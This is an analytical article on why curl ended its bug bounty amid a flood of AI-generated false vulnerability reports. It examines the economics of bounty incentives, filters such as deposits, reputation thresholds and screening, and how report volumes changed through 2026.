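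AMR argued against closing the bounty. Attackers will look for flaws in curl without a reward because they profit from exploiting them, so if researchers lose interest once the pay stops, vulnerabilities will pile up until attackers find them. AMR doubted that many skilled people would put curl first without a financial incentive, and thought the rewards had been good value at roughly 1,100 dollars per vulnerability. Bugcrowd sells bounty programmes and triage, so it has an interest in this view. Still, AMR agreed with much of Stenberg's diagnosis. The people flooding curl "were not hacking; they were gambling", which looks attractive when a platform rewards every valid report and ignores the burden of false ones.

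Michiel Prins co-founded HackerOne, which had a business interest in bounties. He told The Stack that there were ways to limit AI-generated reports without ending the payments, but conceded that these methods may be harder to use for open-source projects, which have few resources and want to stay open to everyone.

Commenters on the technology forum Slashdot disagreed about ending the bounty. In *cURL Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), one called it a "good move" and described how much time Stenberg was losing to bogus reports. Another called it a "bad decision" and wanted curl to charge a deposit, an idea Stenberg rejected in his blog post as too much trouble. A third imagined an attacker who already knew of a flaw in curl and sent fake reports to keep the developers busy. Ending the bounty would not discourage such an attacker, but nobody offered evidence that one existed.

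### Stenberg's doubts

Stenberg never promised that ending the payments would work. When someone on Mastodon doubted that it would stop the slop, he replied, "Nothing can stop it", but said he hoped that removing a strong incentive would slow it down, heise online reported. In his letter of 16 January, he wrote that good reports would keep coming, but qualified this with "We believe, hope really".

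In the blog post, Stenberg acknowledged a "non-zero risk" that the team had guessed wrong and that as many reports would arrive as before. The team would then take further steps, but he preferred not to plan them for something that might not happen. "We never say never," he wrote on daniel.haxx.se about bringing back the bounty, adding that the team might later have reasons to decide differently.

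According to Brockmeier, an audience member at FOSDEM the day after the bounty closed said that reports to their project had increased by 600%, even though it had never paid for them. They asked what they should do, since they had no bounty to turn off. Stenberg answered that every way of limiting bad reports also makes it harder to send good ones. On 4 February he wrote on Mastodon that, judging by the early data, "turning off the bug-bounty may not make much difference".

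## Why would a cash reward attract cheap, weak reports?

Stenberg ended the payments because he thought they tempted people to send bad reports. When a report takes minutes to produce, even a tiny chance of a reward can make it worth sending. But money may not explain why curl's reports rose so sharply in 2025, since other projects that also paid saw no such rise.

### The sender's calculation

Someone who is thinking of sending curl a report gains by sending it when

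p(R + V) > c + s

- p is the chance that the team accepts the report as a vulnerability.
- R is the reward.
- V is the value of anything else that acceptance brings, such as public credit, a CVE to put on a CV, or the satisfaction of helping.
- c is the cost of producing the report, which is mostly the sender's time.
- s is the expected penalty for sending it, such as a ban or a lower reputation score.

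The left side is the sender's average gain, and the right side is the cost. Senders don't know p, so they act on a guess, which may be far too high.

A bounty pays for results rather than hours, but the time a report took used to deter most weak submissions. If a convincing report takes days of reading code, only people with a good chance of success will bother. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a security-industry group, said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that bounties in effect paid hunters "for their effort and skill", and that AI tools were undermining this by making scanning faster and easier.

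Chatbots also made it easy to write a report that, unlike raw scanner output, looks like the result of serious work. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Reports involving AI tended to be more complete but were not necessarily more valid. Maintainers were more likely to confirm a bug when the reporter had used AI to reproduce or diagnose it, but not when the reporter had used AI to write the report.

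While c fell, s stayed close to zero, because accounts were easy to replace and Stenberg thought that losing reputation on HackerOne was only a mild threat, even to experienced users. CyberInsider described one sender who avoided even that loss by closing his fabricated curl report himself as "Not Applicable".

People whose reports failed at curl could also still earn money elsewhere. In May 2025, Stenberg said one slop report had "really pushed me over the limit". According to The New Stack, software engineer Randy Clinton noticed that its sender seemed to have earned more than 1,900 dollars from other organisations on HackerOne, including Adobe and Starbucks. Nobody showed that AI had written those successful reports. But someone who can send similar reports to many companies can make money even if only a few succeed.

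### What a small chance is worth

The bounty paid a little over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. This average is rough because rewards varied with severity and rose over the years. At that average, a report with a 0.5% chance of acceptance would earn an expected $5.75.

Nearly six dollars is decent pay for ten minutes with a chatbot, but for ten hours of studying curl's code it comes to less than 60 cents an hour. The table gives the chance of acceptance needed for each amount of work to break even. The amounts of work and the hourly value of 20 dollars are illustrative, and V and s are set to zero for simplicity.

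| Work on one report | Cost at $20 an hour | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes with a chatbot | $3.33 | 0.3%, or 1 in 345 |
| One hour of checking | $20 | 1.7%, or 1 in 58 |
| Ten hours of study | $200 | 17%, or 1 in 6 |

For someone whose time is worth 2 dollars an hour, the ten-minute report is worthwhile even if its chance of earning a reward is only about 1 in 3,450. The incentive also depends on the reward people have in mind. A 0.5% chance at the 10,000 dollars that curl offered for a CRITICAL flaw is worth 50 dollars on average.

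The weak point in this argument is the value of p, because 0.5% is an assumption and nobody has measured how often curl accepted reports that people made in minutes with a chatbot. If the true chance was zero, no reward could make such a report profitable, however little work it took. In May 2025, Stenberg had not yet seen a valid report made with AI's help, so anyone who knew curl's record would have had little reason to try.

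Most senders probably didn't know their reports were bad. Stenberg acknowledged that many believed the chatbot had found something real. Someone who thinks a report has a 50% chance expects 575 dollars from it, and doesn't worry about penalties for false reports because they don't expect theirs to be false. So AI may have encouraged bad reports both by making them easier to write and by making inexperienced people overconfident.

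The team's decisions may also have looked somewhat random. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of 9,942 published reports to 316 bounty programmes, found that nearly identical reports could get different outcomes and that reporters with better reputations did slightly better. If reporters know this from experience, they can more easily believe that a weak report might be accepted.

Katie Moussouris, who set up bug bounties at Microsoft and for the US government and now runs Luta Security, thinks the size of the reward hardly matters. "Any payment can be enough incentive for low-cost AI labour," she told Computer Weekly. In her view, AI makes it faster and cheaper to "spray and pray", sending many reports in the hope that some will pay, and bounties reward people for doing this. Daniel preferred to follow supply and demand and lower the reward.

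Under this model, Moussouris seems closer to the truth. If a report takes ten minutes and has a 0.5% chance of earning the reward, the reward would have to fall below 667 dollars to deter someone who values an hour at 20 dollars, and below 67 dollars to deter someone who values it at 2. A reward that low would give a professional hardly any reason to spend days on curl. Even the small rewards in the bounty's first year attracted mostly invalid reports.

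### The cost that senders don't pay

Senders don't count the time the curl team spends checking their reports. If each report has a 0.5% chance of acceptance, it takes 200 reports on average to produce one vulnerability. If each takes ten minutes to make, the senders spend about 33 hours and earn 1,150 dollars, or almost 35 dollars an hour. The curl team, at two person-hours per report, spends 400 hours checking them. The senders would still profit even if the vulnerability were worth far less to curl than 400 hours of its developers' time.

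Economists had described this problem long before chatbots. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled a hunter who first searches for possible flaws and can then spend more time checking which of them are real. The hunter's payoff is

b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Here b is the bounty for a valid report, D(t) is the number of possible flaws the hunter finds in t hours, and Φ is the share that are real. W is the value of an hour of the hunter's time, and v is the number of hours spent checking.

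In this formula, checking only reduces the hunter's profit. A hunter who sends everything unchecked still earns the bounty for every real flaw. Checking would only remove the false reports, which the hunter loses nothing by sending. The most profitable choice is therefore not to check at all (v = 0), whatever the size of the bounty. A larger bounty makes the hunter search for longer, which produces more valid and invalid reports in the same proportion.

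In the model, a hunter starts searching only if the expected reward from the first hour is more than the hour is worth to them. Raising the bounty therefore brings in people whose finds are less often real. A tool that produces more possible flaws an hour has the same effect even if the bounty doesn't change, and that is roughly what chatbots did.

The organisation pays to process every report, so it can lose money even on a programme that finds real flaws. In a numerical example, Laszka and colleagues assumed that a valid report was worth ten times the cost of processing any report. More than one report in ten must then be valid for the programme to be worthwhile, even before the organisation pays any bounties. At curl's old confirmed rate of 15%, the valid reports would be worth more than the processing cost. At 5%, the organisation would process twenty reports for each valid one, spending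 twice what that report was worth.

The ratio of ten to one is only an example. Finding a serious flaw in software with billions of installations may be worth far more than ten rounds of triage, but most of that benefit goes to curl's users rather than to the team that checks the reports.

The model is exaggerated in one respect, because checking can help a hunter get paid. A working reproducer makes a report more convincing, and someone who tests a finding may learn how to explain it. But invalid reports were already a problem before AI. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of the reports to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, and HackerOne reported a figure of 54% before it began a campaign to improve quality in 2015. Bounty platforms have since tried filters and penalties, which raise c or s.

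In a more recent model, triage is a reason to pay less. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds the cost of processing reports to an earlier model in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. In the main example, the best bounty is 20.5 units if the company ignores that cost. At a moderate triage burden, it falls to 17.3, and the number of expert researchers taking part drops from about 26 to 15. Once the burden passes a certain point, the best bounty is too low to attract anyone, so the programme in effect shuts down.

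That looks a lot like what curl did, but Oyama and colleagues warned against treating the shutdown as realistic, since real programmes decline gradually and have other options. Their model also contains no worthless reports and assumes that every report costs the same to process. It supports the general idea that a heavy triage burden can make a generous bounty a mistake, but it can't show where that threshold lay for curl. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an article in the journal *Management Science*, reached a related result by another route, identifying situations in which a company should cut its reward as the number of participants grows.

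*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) proposed that open-source projects should measure success by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time rather than possible flaws generated per dollar. A sender with a chatbot has reason to care only about the second measure.

### Do larger rewards bring better reports?

Economists measure how strongly people respond to pay by elasticity, the percentage change in what they supply divided by the percentage change in pay. Sridhar and Ng (2021) used data from HackerOne, where Ng worked, and estimated an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2, which means that doubling the rewards would bring 10 to 20% more reports. They concluded that security researchers were mainly motivated by things other than money.

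Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bounty programme, raising the maximum for its most sensitive systems from 31,337 to 101,010 dollars. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared vulnerabilities reported in the eighteen months before the change with those reported in the six months from July. The average payment rose by 177%, but the number of vulnerabilities rose by only 37%, from about 35 a month to 48. That is an elasticity of about 0.2, in line with the HackerOne estimate.

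The response was much stronger for valuable finds. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the elasticity for flaws in the most sensitive systems was about 7, though with a very wide margin of error. Established researchers turned to these harder targets, and a small group of highly productive newcomers joined them. Something else may have contributed to the rise, and Wang and colleagues were cautious about attributing all of it to the rewards.

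They explained the pattern by dividing researchers into professionals, who depend on bounties for much of their income, and incidental researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product. Incidental researchers need some payment to make a report worth writing, but a larger one makes little difference to them, whereas professionals favor programs that pay more.

This casts doubt on Stenberg's hope that the best researchers would keep reporting without a reward. He told Computer Weekly that skilled people who hunt for bounties full time "focus on projects that pay", and in July 2025 he had accepted that losing some of them might be worth it. The estimated elasticity of 0.2 is a poor guide to what happens when a reward falls to zero, because Google raised rewards that were already large and never removed them. If it did still hold, curl would lose about a fifth of its valid reports, which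 is two or three of the dozen or so vulnerabilities it was confirming each year. Those might be the serious flaws that only professionals find.

The Google study is less helpful on bad reports, because Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed vulnerabilities. But the number of people sending their first report each month, including those who never found anything, hardly changed after Google made its rewards much larger. The main data end in December 2024, before AI tools for writing reports became popular, and the result might be different now that beginners can produce a report in minutes.

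Hunters put more weight on money than the elasticities suggest. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked them what they valued about bounties, and money was the top benefit. But one hunter looked for programmes that paid nothing because vulnerabilities were easier to find there, and another reported flaws to make companies secure, whether or not they paid. These answers can fit a low elasticity if many people want some reward but don't work much harder for a larger one.

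Three hunters in the same study looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws because they doubted they would find a critical one. This suggests the $10,000 prize, which Stenberg blamed for the number of reports marked critical, may have mattered less to experienced hunters than to beginners.

Earnings also vary widely between people, which the average reward doesn't show. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) drew on research that Moussouris co-wrote to argue that a few experts earn most of the money while everyone else competes for the little that remains. curl's payments followed this pattern, with Harry Sintonen collecting more than a third of the money up to late 2024. A beginner who took 1,150 dollars as the typical reward, and 15% as the typical chance of getting it, would have greatly overestimated their likely income.

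### Why curl and not Ruby or Rails?

Rewards and cheap AI don't seem to be enough to cause a flood of reports, because most other paying projects didn't have one. In January 2026, Stenberg published a chart of HackerOne's figures comparing curl with other open-source bounty programmes over the previous four quarters. curl's reports had risen sharply, while reports to other paying projects, such as Node.js and Ruby on Rails (both used to build websites) and the programming language Ruby, had mostly stayed flat or declined slightly, according to daniel.haxx.se.

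This is strong evidence that a reward alone doesn't produce a flood of reports, even when everyone has access to chatbots. But the comparison was already going out of date. The Node.js team received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* gives the usual number as six or seven a month. A chart of quarterly figures would barely show a surge that began in mid-December.

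Curl received twenty reports in the first sixteen days of January, a rate of about 38 a month. Node.js was receiving nearly as many by then, so curl may have been an early case rather than a unique one. The HackerOne figures also combined the other projects into a single line, which could hide a rise in one of them.

curl's lead in 2025 still needs an explanation, and nobody seems to have tested any of the possible answers. What follows is conjecture.

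Fame is one possible explanation. curl is on billions of devices, and a CVE in it would impress an employer, which makes V larger. Stenberg's complaints about slop also brought the bounty a lot of publicity. But Ruby and Node.js are famous among programmers too, and Sridhar and Ng found that a company's size and brand had little effect on how many reports it received. Their data predate the AI boom, when a beginner who chose a target for its name still had to find something to report.

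Curl may also have attracted these reports because it was unusually pleasant to deal with. The team replied quickly and finished triage within about a day on average in the bounty's first year, according to daniel.haxx.se. Someone sending many reports would rather get a quick answer than wait for weeks. Testing this explanation would require comparing curl's response times with those of other projects.

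curl's programming language may have made it an easy target, since programs in C are prone to the kind of memory errors that chatbots kept inventing. This might explain the difference from Rails, which is written in Ruby. It works less well for Ruby and Node.js, because the main version of Ruby is itself written in C and Node.js contains a great deal of C++.

The terms of the reward could also matter, but they were probably similar for Node.js and curl, because the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund, paid for both projects' rewards. Comparing what each project paid, and for which flaws, would help settle this.

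Michiel Prins of HackerOne gave a different explanation in Computer Weekly. He said open-source projects often have small teams and fewer safeguards to stop bad reports from reaching developers, whereas most of HackerOne's customers pay someone else to check reports first. This helps explain why a flood of bad reports hurt curl so much, but not why curl received more reports than other open-source projects.

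The timing is also hard to explain by money alone. curl had offered rewards since 2019, and Stenberg told Computer Weekly that the number of reports was fairly stable for years before it doubled in 2025. Oyama and colleagues also noted that, for bounties in general, the surge came after AI tools spread, not after any change in rewards. The money could still have mattered, because a reward that attracts few people when a report takes days may attract many when it takes minutes. Stenberg thought money didn't fully explain the rise and that several causes had probably combined.

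The best way to separate them would be to compare curl with similar projects that had never paid. Brockmeier heard about one such project at FOSDEM, and reports had surged there anyway. A single unnamed project isn't conclusive, but it suggests that V can be enough on its own. When R is zero, people still gain from sending a report if pV exceeds c + s, and a chatbot can make c so small that the hope of credit, or of being helpful, is worth the few minutes it takes.

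## Could curl have kept paying and filtered the reports?

Curl probably could not have kept paying with the filters it had in 2025. The team tried several before it ended the rewards, but most of them relied on honest answers or stopped working when the sender opened a new account. A refundable deposit might have worked better, but Stenberg thought it would be a burden to run and would shut out honest reporters. HackerOne's identity checks and automatic screening came only in the summer of 2026, months after the bounty closed.

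A filter can change the sender's incentives by making a report harder or more expensive to produce, raising the penalty for a bad one or lowering the reward. It can also leave those incentives unchanged and have somebody else check the reports.

### Asking about AI

From May 2025, anyone who reported a flaw to curl on HackerOne had to say whether they had used AI to find it or write the report. According to heise online's *cURL maintainer*, people who said yes could expect to answer a lot of questions to prove that actual intelligence was involved. The rule was meant to make careless AI use more work.

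In the FOSDEM talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg said the rule worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Admitting it meant extra work, which people could avoid by lying unless the team noticed. The extra work therefore fell on honest people, including those who had used AI only to translate a genuine report.

The questions were a weak test anyway, because a chatbot can answer them too. *Curl is Done With AI Slop* (Rudra, 2025) describes a false report from December 2024 about curl's internet-address functions. When Stenberg asked a follow-up question, the reporter replied with another long block of AI-generated text. The team has to read such answers before it can dismiss them.

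### Bans and ridicule

A ban costs a reporter whatever they could still have earned from the account. That may be a lot for an established bug hunter, but a newcomer loses only the few minutes it takes to open another account. If that takes five minutes and the newcomer values an hour at $20, the ban adds $1.67 to the cost of the next report. A ten-minute report with a 0.5% chance of earning the average reward has an expected profit of $2.42 before counting the new account, so someone who needed a new account for every report would still expect to make 75 cents on each one.

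Bans also come too late to save the team any work on a sender's first report. Stenberg complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that when one sender went away, there were "a thousand more". He had expected GitHub users to mind a ban more because they tend to keep their accounts longer. But when curl moved to GitHub, he found that its pages for private security reports had no direct "block user" option.

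Public ridicule can hurt people who don't mind losing an account, if they care about the name attached to it. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that it had worked to some degree, but hadn't stopped the reports. Ridicule may also scare off beginners who have found a real problem but aren't sure of it. Nobody has measured this effect, but it would conflict with Stenberg's wish, on his slides for the talk Brockmeier reported, for "everyone to be able to report issues".

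Publishing rejected reports is useful even without the mockery, because outsiders can see how the team reached its decision. curl still publishes every report, valid or not, once the team has dealt with it.

### Reputation

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes their report as "not applicable". In August 2025, Patrick Monnerat suggested in a reply to Stenberg on curl's mailing list that the project consider reports only from people whose reputation was above zero. Someone with a bad record could not get around this rule by opening a new account, because the new account would not qualify either.

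Stenberg thought requiring a minimum reputation score was worth trying, but only if HackerOne turned people away before they wrote a report, and he said "HackerOne has no such setting". Accepting a report and then closing it because of the sender's score felt "icky" to him, even disrespectful.

That is puzzling, because HackerOne had launched something very similar in 2016. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* described a requirement for a minimum "signal" (a score for the quality of a person's past reports), with four levels of strictness. Stenberg may have meant that there was no threshold for reputation, which is a separate score, or curl's free programme may not have included the signal requirement. In January 2026 he wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the reputation system and "available program settings" had not been sufficient, but he didn't say which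 settings curl had used, so it is unclear whether curl ever tried a strict threshold.

A threshold has to allow for newcomers, who have no record. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, people below a project's threshold get three trial reports, shared across all the projects whose thresholds they miss. If all three fail, they must wait 90 days for more. This limits one account to about twelve failed reports a year, but its owner can open another account and get three more immediately.

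The alternative is to shut newcomers out. Node.js set a threshold in January 2026 that still let them in, but on 19 February it stopped taking HackerOne reports from new researchers without a signal score and told them to contact its team through a chat service instead. A similar rule could have lost curl valid reports. By late 2024 its bounty had made 69 payments to 27 people, so 27 of the payments (39%) went to someone curl had never paid before. Some of these people surely had a good record with other projects, but a strict rule would have turned away the rest.

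A threshold would also have missed some of the slop. The user who sent the false WebSocket report in 2023 had a decent reputation, and the sender who pushed Stenberg "over the limit" in May 2025 seemed to have earned money from other companies.

Identity checks deal with replacement accounts more directly. Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began to require them for programmes that pay, according to *Navigating the AI Wave*, an update from the company's head of operations (Lee, 2026). Programmes that don't pay stayed open to everyone, so curl would have got this protection only if it had kept its bounty.

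### A deposit

On the day Stenberg first publicly considered dropping the rewards, Demi Marie Obenour asked him on the mailing list whether curl could require an up-front bond. The reporter would get the money back if the report was good and lose it otherwise.

If p is the chance of acceptance, R the reward and F the deposit, the sender expects to gain pR and to lose (1 − p)F. Even for someone whose time is worth nothing, a report stops being profitable when

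F > pR / (1 − p)

With the average reward of $1,150 and a 1% chance of acceptance, the break-even deposit is $11.62. A $12 deposit would therefore make a report with a 1% chance lose money on average, but would barely change the expected return on a report with a 50% chance. The table assumes ten minutes of work on the 1% report and ten hours on the 50% report, at $20 an hour.

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward | Cost of work | Expected loss of deposit | Profit without deposit | Profit with deposit |
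|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11.50 | $3.33 | $11.88 | $8.17 | −$3.71 |
| 50% | $575 | $200 | $6 | $375 | $369 |

A deposit would have to be about 101 dollars to deter someone with a 1% chance of winning the 10,000 dollars for a CRITICAL flaw. But senders act on the chance they believe they have. Someone who trusts a chatbot and thinks a worthless report has a 50% chance would pay 12 dollars, at least the first time. Losing the money might teach them something, which a ban on a disposable account often doesn't.

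In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that the team would charge people who sent slop for the time they wasted if it could. By July he accepted that a refundable fee would probably slow them down "significantly", but called it "rather hostile" for a project that wants to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one. When he closed the bounty, he objected that taking payments from many countries is complicated, that refunds and disputes make more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine finds.

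The first two are about administration. At three or four reports a week, curl would have handled up to 200 deposits a year, worth only about 2,400 dollars in total. But the purpose would have been to save triage time, and at two person-hours per report, deterring two reports a week would have freed about 200 hours a year. That would probably have justified the bookkeeping if a platform had run the payments. Without one, the same small team would have had to build and run the system.

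The objection about honest reporters is harder to answer. Twelve dollars is six hours' pay for somebody earning 2 dollars an hour, and some people cannot easily pay online at all. A user who happens to find a flaw and doesn't care about the reward has no reason to risk a deposit. Honest people would lose deposits too. Obenour mentioned reporting several things as security issues that turned out not to be, usually because of legitimate disagreement. Up to late 2024, curl's bounty had brought in 92 ordinary bugs and 73 vulnerabilities, so if only vulnerabilities earned a refund, more people who helped curl would have lost their deposits than got them back. Refunding ordinary bugs as well would fix that, but would give reporters another decision to dispute.

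curl could have asked for a deposit only from people who wanted the reward and let everyone else report for free. That would keep the door open for the casual user, and also for anyone sending slop in the hope of credit or in the sincere belief that it was true.

A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed a fee of 10 dollars and a reward of 20. Only people who thought their report more likely right than wrong would then expect to gain. But a successful reporter would make 10 dollars after the fee, which is too little to motivate a professional to spend a week on curl's code.

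### What the research favours

Deposits have more support in economic theory than they had from Stenberg. Laszka and colleagues, whose model explains why bounty hunters have no reason to check their finds, also used it to compare three remedies. The first accepts reports only from people with a high enough share of valid ones. The second limits how often each person may send reports. The third, which they proposed and called a validation reward, raises the bounty but deducts a fixed amount for every invalid report. A forfeited deposit has the same effect on the sender, except that the project collects the money in advance, so it can also penalize newcomers, who have no earnings to deduct from.

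Laszka and colleagues used a numerical example in which a fifth of what hunters find is real. They calculated how much each rule could improve the organisation's net benefit, first with hunters who are all good at checking and then with a second group who are worse at it.

| Rule | All hunters check well | Some check badly |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on number of reports | 55% | 13% |
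| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction does best in the mixed group because each hunter can decide how much checking is worthwhile. A single accuracy standard holds everyone to the same level, so weaker checkers waste effort or leave. The limit on reports is the easiest to get wrong, because a limit that is too loose has no effect and one that is too tight makes the organisation lose valid reports.

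These percentages depend on invented parameters, so we can't use them to estimate how much curl would have gained. The model also assumes that hunters know how often they are right and that a project can keep track of who they are, but neither assumption holds for a beginner with a chatbot and a new account.

According to HackerOne figures cited by Laszka and colleagues, signal requirements and limits on reports cut the invalid share from 54% to around 25%, which means 72% fewer invalid reports for each valid one. In 2025, curl received about 19 failed reports for each vulnerability. The same proportional cut would leave between five and six, and bring the confirmed rate back to roughly 15%, where it was before the slop. But HackerOne measured this years before chatbots, and curl may already have had part of the benefit, since most programmes have long had a mild threshold by default.

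### Smaller rewards

Cutting the average reward enough to deter ten-minute reports would have left little pay for professionals. It could also have weakened the other filters. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, none of the three rules helps if the bounty is too low, because hunters stop looking for flaws when the pay doesn't justify the work of checking.

A more promising option was to reduce only the 10,000-dollar reward for a CRITICAL flaw, which Stenberg blamed for exaggerated severity claims. At 2,000 dollars, the amount curl offered in 2019, a reporter who imagined a 1% chance of winning the reward would have valued that chance at 20 dollars instead of 100. But the smaller reward might also have put off the people able to find a critical flaw, because Wang and colleagues found that the response to money was strongest for the most valuable flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty set the amounts,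 so curl could not have made this change alone.

### Why code was easier to filter

curl had much less trouble with proposed changes to its code, which anyone can also send. Before a developer spends any time on a pull request, about 200 automatic jobs build and test the changed code and scan it for mistakes. If it fails, the contributor has to fix it. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that other projects were getting AI slop as pull requests but curl, so far, was not having this problem. The tests may not deserve all the credit, since the bounty paid nothing for pull requests either.

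The same jobs can't check a vulnerability report, because the code it concerns has already passed them. A computer can run a proposed change to see whether anything breaks, but there is no general test for a report's argument about what an attacker could do. Even when the bug is beyond doubt, as with the endless loop of 2022, people can disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. Stenberg also found that GitHub's automatic jobs do not work in the private copies of a project meant for fixing undisclosed flaws.

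Requiring a reproducer would come closest to such a test. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) noted that some programmes already required specific information to improve weak reports, and in *Raising the bar* GitHub asks newcomers to its bounty to build a working demonstration before they submit. This makes submitting a guess take more effort. Stenberg did not list such a requirement among the measures curl had tried.

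Asking for a reproducer would not have stopped evilginx, who supplied server code, a script and a fake debugger session. The project would have needed an automated test that ran the code against a clean copy of curl and rejected the report if nothing happened. That could work well for memory errors, which standard tools can detect. It would work less well for flaws that need rare timing or an unusual system, or that someone has found by reading the code and cannot yet trigger. Reporters could also pass the test with a program that crashes because it uses libcurl wrongly, which curl does not normally count as a vulnerability, so someone on the team would still have to review the reports that passed.

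### Letting someone else look first

Screening by HackerOne would have saved the curl team work, but it would have done little to deter people from sending false reports, which earn nothing whoever rejects them. Most of HackerOne's customers pay for this service, whereas curl used the platform for free. If an outside screener charged 50 dollars an hour and spent an hour on each report, screening the twenty reports received for each real vulnerability in 2025 would have cost 1,000 dollars, nearly as much as the average reward. The screener would also have needed to know C and curl's protocols well enough to tell a subtle flaw from an invented one.

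Simple automatic filters were cheaper but crude. HackerOne's *Reducing Noise* describes triggers that act when a report does or doesn't contain a chosen word. For example, curl could have flagged every report that mentioned strcpy, but this would also have flagged genuine reports of strcpy flaws and missed reports that invented some other problem.

AI can now do much more of this work. Lee wrote in November 2026 that HackerOne's agents were processing nearly half of all reports, closing clear spam, duplicates and invalid claims at least as accurately as its human analysts. But these are the simpler cases, and curl lost the most time on reports that looked credible.

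Screening could also have missed real flaws, and Stenberg warned in his FOSDEM slides about AI analysers that dismiss valid reports. The bounty was bringing in about a dozen vulnerabilities a year, so a screener that wrongly closed 5% of them would have missed about one every twenty months. Ending the payments was safer only if it would make curl miss even fewer. HackerOne limits the risk by sending a closed report back to a person if the researcher comments on it, but someone with a chatbot can produce that comment in seconds.

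## Did ending the payments reduce the reports?

Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports for long. curl received about two a week in February 2026, the first month without rewards, but more than eight a week by mid-April, over twice the 2025 average. Reports of invented vulnerabilities almost disappeared that spring. Ending the rewards may have deterred some of them, but better AI tools probably contributed more to the decline. People also began reporting several times as many real vulnerabilities to curl, which the end of the rewards can't explain, and other projects noticed the same change.

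### The quiet February

In his weekly letter of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent but that it was too early to rely on this. Curl had moved its reporting to GitHub on the day the payments stopped, and some AI slop had already reached the new inbox. In his letter of 27 February, he wrote that curl had received eight reports in total while it took reports on GitHub, one of which identified a vulnerability.

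The size of that drop depends on the comparison. Stenberg had counted three or four reports a week in September 2025, and at that rate curl would have received 13 or 14 in the same 27 days. Chance alone would produce eight or fewer about one time in thirteen, so this comparison isn't very convincing. But in the first half of January curl had received almost nine reports a week, and at that rate it would have received about 34 in 27 days, which is too far above eight for chance to explain the difference.

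A rush for the last rewards might explain part of the drop in February. Anyone who had found a flaw in January had a good reason to report it before the 31st, which would leave fewer reports for February. But the rush doesn't explain the high January rate, because most of the twenty reports behind that figure probably came in before Stenberg opened his pull request on the 14th.

Stenberg suspected that the move to GitHub was partly responsible. He thought the "sloptimists", as he called them, might not have worked out where to send their reports yet, and might come back once curl returned to HackerOne. New reports arrived as soon as curl switched back at the end of the month. He told subscribers to his letter that it felt as if people had been waiting for the old inbox to reopen.

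### High-quality chaos

Stenberg was slow to conclude that the slop had gone. In his letter of 13 March he wrote only that it "may have dropped", and a week later he wrote that obvious slop was still less frequent than before the bounty ended. His weekly counts of new reports were six in his letter of 20 March, ten on 4 April and seven on 11 April. By 18 April the average was one new report every 20 hours, or 8.4 a week.

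Four days later, he wrote in the blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. By late May he was counting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

| Period | Reward | Sent through | Reports a week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
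|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3–4 | Under 5% |
| 1–16 January 2026 | Yes | HackerOne | Almost 9 | No overall figure |
| February | No | GitHub | 2 | 1 of 8 |
| Mid-April | No | HackerOne | 8.4 | 15–16% |
| Late May | No | HackerOne | Over 7 | No figure |
| July | No | Closed | None accepted | None |
| Late August | No | HackerOne | A trickle | None in one week |
| Third week of October | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day | No figure |
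| Third week of November | No | Mostly GitHub | 8 | 0 of 8 |

Reports had already doubled from their 2025 level in early January 2026, while curl was still paying, so Stenberg's usual comparison of 2026 with 2025 makes it look as if they doubled after the payments ended. In April, curl received about as many reports without a reward as it had in January with one. If ending the payments reduced the number of reports at all, the effect was visible for about a month.

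### From the summer to December

Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the team would take no security reports from 1 July to 3 August so that its members could rest. In his letter of 23 August, he wrote that few reports were coming in, even three weeks after the form reopened. Reports then began to arrive faster. By mid-September Stenberg had emptied the inbox and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a release, but half a dozen new reports arrived before the week ended.

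In April, curl published eight vulnerabilities with one release, the most since a security audit in 2016, Stenberg wrote in his letter of 8 May. It published 24 with the release of 14 October, according to his letter of 16 October. About ten new reports arrived every day during the week after that release, he wrote on 24 October, and he spent most of that week sorting them out.

The pace fell again, to eight reports in the week before 21 November, and none of them was a vulnerability. On 5 December Stenberg wrote that curl was still getting "quite a large amount" of reports. They had become harder to count because, under a policy from late October, most now went straight to GitHub. Nineteen vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release.

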